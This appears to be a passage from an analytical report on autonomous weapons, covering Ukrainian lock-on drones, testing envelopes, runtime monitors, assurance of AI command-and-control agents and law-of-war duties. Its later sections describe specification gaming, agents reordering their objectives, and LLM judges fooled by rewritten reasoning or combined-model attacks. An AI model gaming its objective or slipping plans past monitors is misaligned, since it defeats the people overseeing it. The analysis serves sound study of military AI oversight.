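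An accident can be inevitable in the long run and still be made much rarer, so the theories conflict less than they seem to. They disagree mainly about how much practice can reduce accidents. A carrier's flight crew handles landings every day and sees at once when something goes wrong. A Patriot crew may never face a real missile attack, so it has to learn from simulations, which, as Hawley notes, rarely reproduce extreme situations well. Reliability can also lapse on carriers. On the Truman, an arresting wire failed in May 2025 and the ship lost another F/A-18. U.S. Fleet Forces Command lists poor maintenance, low manning and insufficient training among the causes.

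*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that both theories overlook how armed forces buy and develop software. Its cases include the Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns and the 2017 collision of the USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the McCain's crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. Hawley, writing about Patriot, similarly complains that developers fix the requirements early and leave most of the serious evaluation until the design is nearly complete, when it is too late to change much.

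Inquiries are an incomplete basis for choosing between these explanations because they begin with a failure. Investigators can find a broken IFF set on the night of an accident, but they seldom count the nights when the same fault did no harm. They also rarely count the attacks that automation stopped, though the Defense Science Board did consider them. It judged Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success while recommending more operator control. Hawley accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm people who tried to approve every shot. A commander deciding how much control to return to the crew would need to know how many of the nine missiles a manually controlled Patriot would have stopped, but neither the Defense Science Board's summary nor Hawley estimates this.

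## Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack without a link

Pilots in Ukraine often lose contact with an attack drone just before it hits. Many fly small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which they steer by watching video from the onboard camera. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out the pilot's signal within about 200–300 metres. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers sometimes interrupt it. Some larger drones use Starlink satellites instead, but a steep dive can break that connection too, as a Ukrainian drone analyst explains in HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*.

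Developers on both sides have responded with terminal guidance, software that steers the drone over the last stretch of its flight towards a target the pilot has already picked. Crews can then attack even when they expect to lose the ability to correct the weapon.

### From lock-on to impact

CSIS describes the procedure for VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area while the screen shows how badly jamming affects the signal. If the link weakens, he can switch on a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has passed the jammed zone. When he sees a target in the enlarged part of the picture, he marks it and activates the lock. The software then tracks the marked spot from frame to frame and steers towards it. The drone continues towards the target even if the link fails, but while the link holds, the pilot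 can still nudge it towards a weaker part of a tank.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a camera and a small computer that do much the same job for about $50 to $100. One algorithm tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as the target moves.

CSIS puts the average range of target recognition in combat at 1 km. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, a drone that locks on at that distance takes 36 seconds to reach the target. If a jammer cuts the link 250 metres from the target, nobody can correct the drone during the last nine seconds, and the pilot can't see what happens.

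Under the US definitions this is a semi-autonomous weapon because an operator selects the target, but the software can alter the selection. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex says his guidance system has been trained on objects such as cars and motorcycles. If he places the mark imprecisely from 2 or 3 km away, the software moves it onto the car. This helps when the car is the only object nearby, but if two cars are close together, the software could move the mark to the wrong one.

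A drone can also lose its lock after the pilot has chosen the right target. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 munition locked on to an armoured vehicle but veered away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris.

### Drones that choose their own targets

Some drones search an area for a type of object, such as a fuel truck, and attack one that no person has picked out. These are autonomous weapons under the US definition. Press reports often use "AI drones" both for these and for drones that finish an attack on a target a person picked, although the evidence for the use of each kind differs a great deal.

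Lock-on is well documented on both sides. Pavlov and Hunder report that by November 2025 Ukraine had introduced dozens of lock-on systems and installed some of them in thousands of drones, and that Russia had also deployed the technology. Stepanenko reports that in May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operators have chosen. However, lock-on is not yet the normal way to fight. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, June 2026) still described drones that pilots flew by hand, with neural networks steering the final approach.

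The main evidence for Russian drones that select their own targets is a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert's account, which Stepanenko relays. The expert said that in May 2025 Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in test groups of two to six, and that the drones detected, classified and selected targets without an operator's approval. The expert also listed the drone's camera, processor and storage, so specialists may have examined wreckage. Hardware can show that a drone was able to choose a target, but not that it did so on a particular flight. Stepanenko concluded that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale.

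Ukraine's nearest thing to a documented case is Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, when it smuggled drones in trucks to places near Russian air bases. According to Ukraine, some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along planned routes, and their warheads detonated automatically when they detected targets. This account comes from Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian summary of reporting by Business Insider. Ukraine claims 41 aircraft were hit, but that figure does not show how many drones finished their attacks without a link. People had chosen the bases and routes beforehand, and few civilian objects on a military airfield look like a parked bomber.

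An officer in Ukraine's First Corps Azov, whose unit attacks Russian supply trucks up to 250 km away, gave a more recent account in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. He said the software can recognise a type of target and attack it without the operator. The unit's policy is that the operator decides, so the interview establishes that the capability exists, but not that the crew used it in any particular strike.

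### What the hit rates count

The most quoted figures come from the CSIS report that Kateryna Bondar published in March 2025. Front-line operators told CSIS that most small, cheap FPV drones succeed on only about 10–15% of missions, and that even highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. CSIS says autonomous navigation raises the rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. This is the source of the claim that guidance makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed. By these figures, the gain for a highly skilled pilot would be closer to a doubling.

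CSIS also reports that crews now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are roughly what the percentages imply (at a 12% hit rate, a crew needs about eight drones per hit on average), so they may not be independent evidence.

Bondar relied on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Breaking Defense notes that she had advised Kyiv. The manufacturers want sales, and Ukraine wants investment in its drone industry. Their estimates may still be right, and the officials are well placed to know, but estimates from interviews are weaker evidence than a log of every launch.

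The success rate also depends on whether it is counted from launch or from lock. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 40 get close enough to lock on, and 30 hit. The unit could truthfully report a success rate of 75% per lock or 30% per launch. Comparing the 75% with an unguided drone's rate per launch would greatly exaggerate the benefit of guidance. The rate also depends on what counts as a hit. Crews expect a guided drone to strike within what they call a reasonable radius, and such a strike may disable a tank without destroying it.

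One Ukrainian manufacturer, who had tested machine vision for almost two years, said in May 2025 that it was still "raw" and worked "mediocrely" on front-line drones, according to Stepanenko. The manufacturer said it usually worked on fixed-wing drones, but crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. Another company, ZIR System, claims automatic detection and lock-on at 1 km. Different cameras and drones may explain the disagreement, which is a reason not to apply one percentage to all of them.

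In the March 2026 interview mentioned earlier, which Air Force Times also carries, the drone maker Ihor Matviyuk estimated that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because of camouflage, but he gave no count of trials. His figure seems to concern finding or acquiring a target, so it doesn't contradict a high hit rate after a pilot has marked one. If software captured 45% of targets and the drones then hit 75% of those, they would hit about a third of all the targets. Matviyuk's estimate is more credible because he describes the limits of autonomy despite having an interest in selling it. He thinks automatic targeting suits large offensives against targets that are not camouflaged.

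### Fixes that last a month or a season

The Azov officer says that GPS or a set of radio frequencies may work today and be useless in a month, and that everything from navigation to control can change in three months. He attributes about 10% of Russian counter-drone efforts to electronic warfare. The rest includes nets, interceptor drones and men with shotguns. Russian troops hang nets over roads far behind the front and post a gunner every 50 metres along critical stretches.

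They also try to defeat the recognition software. Photographs from 2026 show dark green Russian trucks covered in white stripes or leaf-like swirls, which The War Zone says are meant to confuse AI-assisted drones. It is unclear whether this works. CSIS reports that both sides use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, and that fog, rain, snow and darkness make ordinary and infrared cameras less effective. Software trained on summer footage may therefore have to cope with both painted trucks and snow in the same month.

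Some advantages last longer than the officer's warning suggests. Russian forces began using fibre-optic drones in large numbers in mid-2024. These drones send their signals through a cable, which jammers can't affect. More than a year later, War Room (2025) reported that measures to disrupt them were still in development. Azov's long-range strikes on supply roads began in January or February 2026. In late September, similar drones were still doing damage despite Russian efforts to adapt, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*.

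Ukrainian developers keep up with battlefield changes by using small recognition models that they can train on few images, retrain quickly and run on cheap chips. The images come from their own missions, social media and selected material that the defence ministry lets them use in a protected system. Brigade workshops speed up the exchange of information between pilots and manufacturers. One that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) visited was in daily contact with pilots and told manufacturers about changes in Russian technology. Since June 2026, the ministry's TrophyLab has also given approved companies technical findings from captured Russian equipment, according to Tech.eu's *Make robots fight instead of people* (2026).

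Public accounts contain much less detail on how anyone tests an update. Azov tested its long-range modifications for about a month before using them in combat. The American company Shield AI flew its V-BAT reconnaissance drone against seven jammers at a Ukrainian range, then sent it 95 km into contested territory, where it found an air-defence battery. Both were serious trials of whether an aircraft can fly and communicate, but they did not measure whether retrained software confuses a civilian lorry with a military one.

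A fix for jamming could also be obsolete by the end of a month of testing. Recognition software may stay useful for longer because an army can't replace its trucks in a month, although it can repaint them in an afternoon. Retraining the software on repainted trucks might make it worse at recognising something else, as happened with one type of camouflage in the Dutch experiment. A quick check would need to include old targets and civilian vehicles as well as the repainted trucks.

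The Azov officer argues that every unit should have its own laboratory, because drones don't give their best results straight out of the box. Unit laboratories are probably a good way to keep drones flying. But if forty units each change the antenna, camera or software, a test of the factory model is a poor guide to the drones they launch.

### What the crew decides before launch

A radio link cannot be guaranteed to last until impact. A fibre-optic cable is more likely to last, and Stepanenko reports that both armies turned to cables partly because machine vision was not ready. A crew that uses radio or satellite controls the attack mainly through the choices it makes before launch or while it still has contact.

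With lock-on, a person sees the actual vehicle and its surroundings less than a minute before impact. If the drone searches for its own target, that time may be much longer. At an assumed 100 km/h, a drone that loses contact at launch and flies 250 km arrives two and a half hours after anyone last judged the situation. By then, a convoy and a bus may have pulled into the same fuel station.

The choice of target also becomes less specific. The Azov officer says that Ukrainian units divide the roads into sections and that intelligence staff tell them which types of vehicle and cargo to look for. Camera images often show that a lorry is a tanker, but seldom what is in the tank or who will use it. An instruction to attack tankers on one road for two hours serves the purpose of cutting off military fuel only while few civilian tankers use that road. That may be a safe assumption on a closed military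 road, but on a highway through occupied cities it needs checking again before each launch. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert warns that a drone flying 200 km on its own could endanger friendly troops or civilians after an error.

Ukrainian crews and companies say they will not hand over the decision to strike. Matviyuk says a strike always follows the operator's command, to protect civilians, and the other Ukrainian drone companies interviewed for the article said the same. According to Pavlov and Hunder, the government's position is that a human must decide. The Azov officer gives a practical reason, that his unit does not want to over-rely on AI. But he also says that a person "usually" takes the final decision and that the whole process can run without one "if necessary". So the restriction is a policy, which a unit short of pilots or under heavy jamming could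 relax without changing the drone.

These promises cover the decision to start an attack, but they don't guarantee a chance to cancel it. A pilot who locks on to a truck has kept the promise even if the link then fails and an ambulance stops beside the truck ten seconds later.

### The robot programmes of autumn 2026

Mykhailo Fedorov, whom Ukraine's president dismissed as defence minister in July 2026, announced an "Army of Robots" on 26 September, a private initiative that will invest in companies and develop its own machines. Military Times' *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots* (2026) reports that he wants a humanoid-like robot proven in combat within six months and a robot assault without accompanying infantry within a year.

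The website for Ukraine's "Army of Robots" initiative calls for "full autonomy", but its promotional video describes people controlling the systems from a safe distance, according to NDTV's *In 'Avengers: Age Of Ultron' Moment, Ukraine Launches 'Army Of Robots'* (2026). Today's ground robots almost always have a human operator, usually connected through Starlink. They carried out more than 25,000 supply and evacuation missions in August, 3.3 times as many as in January. Soldiers still have to occupy the ground after an assault by robots alone, according to The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative*.

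Air defence is further along. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) reports more than a dozen AI-driven gun turrets near Kyiv. The turrets target jet-powered drones, which are easier to tell from civilian objects than a military lorry on a road shared with civilians. Friendly aircraft can still be at risk, as the Patriot shootdowns show.

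### Strikes that nobody sees

Wartime reporting cannot show how often drones with terminal guidance hit the wrong object. When jamming cuts the control link, it often cuts the video too, so the crew may have no video of the strikes that the software finished alone. The explosion destroys the drone's camera and computer. Armies also choose which videos to release and have little reason to release those that show mistakes.

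Hit rates do not measure what the missed drones struck. If 750 of 1,000 guided drones hit their targets, the rate is 75% whether the other 250 all fell in empty fields or 50 of them struck civilian cars. A recorded hit can also be a mistake, if the pilot marked the wrong vehicle and the software followed it. Pavlov and Hunder write only that Mex hit "what appeared to be" a Russian tank.

A second drone can record what the first one strikes. Azov has released a video in which one drone watches the target while another hits it. If units did this for a random sample of attacks, and noted what the pilot meant to hit and what the drone hit, they could estimate the rate of wrong strikes for each season and software version. Observers would still miss some errors, and an extra drone is hard to spare when crews are short of them. Neither army appears to have published such a count.

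## How testing and built-in limits can keep a system in bounds

Because jamming can cut the link to the operator, limits on the weapon have to be in place before launch. Testers can establish where a system works, and engineers can build in rules that keep it from operating elsewhere. These methods work much better for enforcing limits on place and time than for judging whether a strike still serves the commander's purpose.

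### Writing and testing the envelope

An operating envelope for the munitions in the river example might specify flat farmland in summer, daylight, visibility of at least 3 km, five types of self-propelled gun, no decoys and few tracked civilian vehicles. Makers of automated cars write a similar statement, called an operational design domain. Testers then sample scenarios from the stated conditions and report how much of the range they have covered. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) considers borrowing this approach, but cautions that weather, road types and speeds are fairly easy to list in advance, while the conditions of military operations are hard to list and include an adversary.

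Testing even a modest envelope takes many trials. If a detector gets through 300 independent trials without a wrong attack, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate in those conditions is below 1%. Four kinds of weather, four enemy countermeasures, three backgrounds and three dive angles make 144 combinations, which would take 43,200 trials at 300 each. Testers can instead choose 16 combinations that include every pair of conditions at least once, which takes 4,800 trials. This shortcut assumes that no failure requires more than two conditions, so it could miss one that occurs only with snow, netting and a steep dive together. Richard and colleagues note that nobody has validated this assumption for AI agents.

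The commander should base the limits on the tested envelope and on how fast the scene can change. The box should cover only the kind of ground used in testing, and the target class should include only guns that the system was tested against. The time limit is harder to set. A car at 40 km/h crosses a 10 km box in 15 minutes, so a survey just before launch is a poor guide to who is there an hour later. The two-hour limit in the example is therefore too long for the farmland, even if it suits the munition's battery.

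Capping the number of strikes limits the damage from a shared error. In the earlier calculation, twenty identical munitions had a 2% chance of all mistaking the same kind of vehicle for a gun. If only two may strike before somebody checks the results, the worst case falls from twenty wrong strikes to two. The crew can enforce this cap without a radio link by launching two at a time.

A munition can enforce only limits on things it can measure. It has a clock and an estimate of its position, but it can't detect whether the enemy has started using decoys. Somebody on the staff has to watch for that and stop further launches if it happens.

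### Monitors and abstention

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs typically compares the network's internal features for a new image with those for the training images. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the munition does not attack. Suppose the threshold rejects 70% of unfamiliar vehicles and 5% of familiar guns. A stricter threshold would prevent more mistaken attacks but also reject more guns. An unfamiliar vehicle that gets past one munition's monitor would tend to get past the others, because all the munitions carry the same monitor. No such monitor is perfect, and decoys are made to look familiar. Checks on directly measured quantities, such as the radar's viewing angle, are more dependable.

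Other monitors track the system's behaviour and raise an alarm when it departs from a baseline. Richard and colleagues report that baselines which update themselves can detect sudden changes sooner than fixed thresholds, but may adjust to a slow decline and so miss it. For example, if a detector's false-flag rate starts at 2% and grows by a tenth each week, a monitor that compares each week only with the one before may never raise an alarm, although the rate passes 13% after 20 weeks. Richard and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed reference alongside the updating baseline.

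A model can also abstain when its confidence is low. In the earlier example with few guns, the detector flagged 90 guns and 198 other vehicles, so 31% of its flags were right. Suppose a higher confidence threshold leaves 70 guns and 20 other vehicles, which raises the share to 78% but misses 20 guns that were flagged before. Most of the remaining errors are tracked recovery cranes, because the model is confident enough in 5% of cranes to flag them even at the higher threshold. If rescue work then brings in more cranes, until they make up a quarter of all vehicles that aren't guns, the number of wrong flags rises to about 126 and only 36% of flags are right.

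### An override that works in fighters

A simple controller can supervise a complex one. The complex controller chooses the actions, and the simple one checks them against a few rules and takes over before the system breaks a rule. The simple controller is small enough for engineers to verify thoroughly.

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind in F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot as the complex controller. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take in an automatic recovery and compares it with a stored terrain map. Just before the last chance to recover passes, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it saved a student pilot over Arizona who had passed out in a hard turn. This is unusually clear evidence that the override helped, because an unconscious pilot in a steep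 dive would almost certainly have died without it.

The system has an easier job than a similar override on a munition would, because a hill stays where the map shows it, hitting it is always wrong, and climbing away is nearly always safe. The system also waits until the last moment to act, so it does not interrupt normal flying and pilots have little reason to switch it off. An override on a munition could keep it inside its box and stop it attacking after two hours. But the override could protect a rescue crew that is on no map only if it relied on another recogniser to find them. Even if engineers verified the rule "do not attack near people" perfectly, the munition might still fail to detect the people.

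### When the link or navigation fails

A weapon needs a plan for losing the link to its operator. If a munition loses contact while searching, it can still attack, keep searching without attacking, or fly to a safe area and crash there. A rule to break off whenever the link drops would protect civilians but give the enemy an easy defence. In Ukraine, jammers often protect the target, so the rule would cancel many valid attacks in their last seconds. As a compromise, the munition could finish an attack if a person had confirmed the target within, say, the last 15 seconds, and otherwise climb away.

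Losing satellite navigation also weakens the geographic limit. Suppose the munition's possible position error grows by 50 metres a minute without satellite signals. After 20 minutes it could be 1 km from where its computer places it, so it would have to stay 1 km inside every edge of the box to be sure of not leaving. That leaves 64 of the 100 square kilometres, and after 100 minutes no usable area would be left. False satellite signals are worse, because the munition may not detect that its position is wrong, and even a verified override would then enforce the wrong boundary.

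### What would have stopped the munitions

In the river example, the guns that could threaten the crossing have left the box after forty minutes. The munitions could still attack a rescue crane that looks like a gun, or an abandoned gun with rescuers beside it.

| Safeguard | Rescue crane | Abandoned gun with rescuers |
|---|---|---|
| Box, two-hour limit and target class | No protection | No protection |
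| Cap on strikes | Limits further strikes | Limits further strikes |
| Monitor for unfamiliar images | Works if the crane looks unfamiliar | Unlikely to work |
| Abstention at low confidence | Works if the crane scores low | No protection |
| Override enforcing the box and clock | No protection | No protection |
| No attacks without a link | Works only if the link is down | Works only if the link is down |
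| Permission that lapses unless staff confirm working guns in the box | Works after a delay | Works after a delay |

Only the last safeguard checks the assumption behind the order. Suppose the munitions may attack only if a surveillance crew has confirmed working guns in the box within the past ten minutes. If the last confirmation came at minute forty, all attacks would stop by minute fifty, so the munitions could attack without a new confirmation for ten minutes instead of eighty. They would also stop if the enemy jammed the confirmation. A commander may accept that risk over farmland where civilians could appear, but not on a closed military road.

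The guns may still threaten the column from outside the box, so staff would also need to treat the missing confirmation as a reason to find the guns or delay the crossing.

### Turning intent into goals and limits

Engineers can express part of a commander's intent as a goal, a set of constraints and a list of permitted actions. For the river crossing, the goal might be that no gun fires on the column before the last vehicle is across. The constraints would include the box, the time limit and recent confirmation of working guns. The munition might be allowed to search, follow, report and attack, but not to leave the box or choose another kind of target.

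Many planning programs need numbers to weigh one outcome against another. Suppose destroying a gun earns 10 points and hitting another vehicle loses 100. If p is the probability that the target is a gun, an attack gains points on average when 10p is greater than 100(1 − p), so p must exceed 91%. If hitting another vehicle loses only 10 points, the threshold drops to 50%. Few commanders could say which numbers match their intent, and the right numbers change during the operation. Once the column is across, destroying a gun might be worth only 1 point, which would raise the threshold to 99% with the original 100-point penalty, but software with fixed numbers would still attack at 91%.

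A badly chosen score can also reward the wrong behaviour, a problem researchers call specification gaming. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) gives the example of software that learns to prioritise low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. If the munitions earned points for each confirmed hit on a gun, hitting an immobile wreck would be an easy way to earn them.

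Engineers can set a hard constraint without deciding how bad a mistake would be, but somebody has to write the constraint precisely. Richard and colleagues describe tools that check an AI agent's proposed action just before it takes effect and block it if it breaks a written rule. In some designs, engineers formally verify the policy in advance, which makes each check during the operation quick. But a mission goal in ordinary language is less specific than the properties engineers can prove, so the method is better suited to enforcing a mission's outer limits than its purpose.

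Hepworth and colleagues illustrate a fuller kind of order with a fictional robot vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed and to report if its risk of detection rises too far. If a detour adds more than 5% to the journey time, it must notify him and make a recommendation. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%, and the vehicle's message fails to get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when he hears of it during the journey.

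Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well. However, the order included no instructions for what to do if the message failed, and the vehicle responded by relaxing a limit. That is reasonable when delay could kill the patient. In a munition, the same rule would relax the limits just when nobody could check the target. Orders should therefore specify which limits a machine may relax when it loses contact and which it must keep.

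### Sound evidence about a system that has changed

An assurance case is a structured argument that links test evidence to a claim that a system is fit for a stated use. For example, the claim might be that fewer than 1% of a munition's attacks on summer farmland hit the wrong vehicle, and the evidence might be 300 trials without an error. The argument must include reasons to believe that the ground, vehicles and software in those trials were similar enough to those in actual use. It no longer holds if the munition is used in winter, even though the test results are still correct.

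Richard and colleagues examine a harder case, AI agents for command and control. These systems are built around an AI model and pursue a goal over many steps, using tools, memory and sometimes other agents. They screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and from NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. From these practices, they identified eight assumptions about the system being tested, and they think agents weaken all eight.

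| Group | What testers assume | What an agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can define the range of relevant behaviour | Put together new actions as it works |
| Specifiability | They can specify the inputs | Choose its own sources |
| Specifiability | Its tools and connections are known in advance | Gain new ones after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials come from a stable process | Let small early differences grow at each step |
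| Stability | Evidence stays valid until a declared change | Change through memory, with no new software version |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | Reorder its priorities |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Exchange messages with other agents that nobody tested |
| Supervisability | A person can understand it and intervene in time | Work too fast or on too many tasks for a person to follow |

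Suppose a planning agent passes 96 of 100 test scenarios in May. By July, it has stored two months of observations, mixed with its own guesses, and has begun to use a new sensor feed. The May results were accurate and the software's version number hasn't changed, but those results may now be a poor guide to how the agent behaves.

Testing agents separately can also mislead, because two components can each pass a safety test that they would fail together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, but less than 3% of the time by attacking either model alone. The attacker chose that combination to cause harm, so the 43% figure does not predict how often a military system would fail.

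The assumption about objectives bears most directly on commander's intent. An agent may lower a unit's priority because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misunderstood the commander. Richard and colleagues point out that the change looks the same from outside in both cases. To tell the two apart, testers would need to know what information the agent had received and which parts affected its decision. Logs of what the agent consulted may not show what caused its choice.

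### Narrower claims and approvals that expire

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published record does not support broad claims about how such systems behave. They think it could support narrower claims if the methods mature. Testers could approve an agent for one role in stated conditions, check the steps it takes as well as its final answer, enforce critical limits while it runs, and measure how much its behaviour varies between identical runs. For example, they might approve it to propose fire plans for one brigade, using listed sources, while a program blocks any attempt to issue an order.

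Checking every step takes a lot of work, so some researchers use another AI model as a judge. Richard and colleagues consider such judges better suited to exploration and sorting than to certification. In one study they cite, changing an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. An enemy who could influence the written reasoning might get a bad plan past the judge.

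Approvals would also expire. Staff could retest a system when its behaviour moves outside a set range or when a new agent joins its team. They could also keep a frozen copy of the approved system and give it and the working version the same sample of live inputs. If the answers drift apart, the working version's accumulated memory may have changed its behaviour. But if the battlefield has changed, both versions may give the same wrong answer, so the comparison also needs some cases where staff know the right answer.

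Nobody yet knows how large a change should trigger retesting or withdrawal, a question Richard and colleagues call a primary unresolved issue. If the threshold is too strict, units will keep losing the system over trivial changes, and if it is too loose, approval will never lapse. For drones in Ukraine, where a control method may last only a month, a yearly review would be too slow.

Richard and colleagues note that a rising approval rate can mean either that the system has improved or that operators now approve its recommendations out of habit. They recommend recording when operators reject recommendations and why. They did not assess whether methods exist to show that people can supervise agents. That would require human-factors studies, which were outside their review, and a measured baseline of the agent's behaviour against which to judge a person's trust.

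The paper infers most of the weaknesses from the properties of agents rather than demonstrating them in military tests. Classified programmes may have solved some of these problems, and many of the proposed remedies come from preprints. The warning about systems that change is still persuasive, because adding memory and new tools is a common way to make an agent useful.

### Fewer independent testers

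The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether new weapons work before they reach troops. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) says a review found redundant and non-essential functions that hindered rapid deployment.

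*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, lists 89 authorised civilian posts at the Pentagon's weapons testing office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The testing office had therefore regained some posts by January but still had only about half as many as in May. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a higher figure of 126 civilian posts before the cut, which would make the reduction larger.

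The number of programmes the Pentagon's testing office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some left the list because testing had ended or the Pentagon had cancelled them, so staff losses do not explain the whole drop. But the list covered only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast track for new weapons. Remaining staff told GAO they had more programmes to oversee, some outside their expertise. Military Times reports particular gaps in electronic warfare, the field that includes jamming. Stopping a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

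GAO reported a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not report a confirmed case. Hegseth openly accepted more risk in buying weapons in order to reduce risk in operations. That could be a good trade if an existing weapon is failing and a replacement works. But when AI has to cope with new conditions, less testing may mean that troops discover its faults on the battlefield.

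Standard methods for testing the AI models themselves are also unfinished. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that a Pentagon team will develop an assessment framework under the 2026 defence authorisation act. They want more funding for testing in the meantime, including on whether decision support systems keep following their operators' intent under time pressure.

By August 2026, the testing office had removed its annual reports from its public website, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Readers now need a Defense Department access card, even for reports that had been public for years. An official said that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US weaknesses from the reports. That risk is real, since an enemy could exploit a list of conditions in which a recogniser fails. But two senior members of Congress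 objected that public reports help ensure critical faults get fixed.

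## What law and military policy require of commanders and legal advisers

The law of war requires a commander to do what is feasible to check a target and limit harm to civilians, so whether an attack is lawful depends partly on what testers have found and passed on. The main text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and binds more than 170 states. Its drafters had in mind people who plan, launch and watch attacks, so some of its rules are hard to apply when a machine carries out the last part of an attack alone.

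### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A working self-propelled gun nearly always meets both conditions. A wrecked and abandoned gun may not meet the second, unless the enemy could repair it. A civilian rescue crane meets neither, but a crane of the same make that the enemy army uses to recover its guns meets both. The munitions in the river example can identify only an object's class, so their instructions rely on assumptions about the circumstances.

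Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The Protocol gives no formula for comparing the two. The advantage can disappear while the expected harm stays the same. At launch, the commander might accept a small risk to farm workers in order to stop guns from firing on the column. At minute forty, the attack would mostly destroy wrecks at the same risk to the workers, so an attack that was proportionate may have become unlawful.

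The law still permits attacks that don't serve the commander's intent. For example, a working gun that can no longer reach the crossing remains a military objective, so a munition could lawfully destroy it without helping the column.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Staff with an hour to spare may therefore be required to check a second sensor or phone the local rescue service, even if staff under fire would not be.

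### The duty to cancel or suspend

The most important rule when conditions change is Article 57(2)(b), under which "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The rule doesn't specify who must act, but the 1987 commentary of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) applies it above all to the people carrying out the attack, such as a pilot who sees that the supposed barracks is a school.

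Britain declared in 1998 that the duty to cancel an attack applies only to people who have the authority and the practical possibility to do so. With these munitions, the operator has both while the link works, though only for nine seconds. Once the enemy jams the link, nobody can cancel the attack.

On a narrow reading, nobody breaks the rule if the link fails at minute ten and a munition hits the rescue crane at minute seventy, because nothing became apparent to anyone who could have stopped the strike. On a stricter reading, a commander can't escape the duty by choosing a weapon that makes it impossible to perform. The stricter reading seems better, because under the narrow one a force would have weaker obligations the less it could see. However, the text supports the stricter reading only indirectly, through the duties to take constant care and to choose suitable weapons. In practice,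 this reading means the commander has to meet the duty before launch. A commander who allowed a two-hour search instead of requiring fresh confirmation every ten minutes would have to explain why the safer option was not feasible.

A related difficulty is deciding what counts as one attack. If sending twenty munitions into the box for two hours is a single attack, the commander assesses it once, on information that may be two hours old by the end. If each munition's dive is a separate attack, no person assesses most of them. Treating each launch as an attack is a workable compromise. Launching the munitions two at a time would then give the staff ten chances to check the facts.

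Information can also fail to reach the person who needs it. In the example, a surveillance crew might see the guns leave while the operator who could recall the munitions does not. The duty to cancel has little effect unless that crew knows that the sighting matters and whom to call.

### States outside the Protocol

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. Israel, Iran, India and Turkey are not parties either, but Russia and Ukraine are. States outside the Protocol are still bound by customary law, which arises from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. A 2005 ICRC study found that distinction, proportionality and the main precautions are customary law. The study's version of the duty to cancel is slightly softer than the Protocol's, since a force must do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack.

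The United States disputes parts of that study but accepts these basic principles. In July 2023, the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

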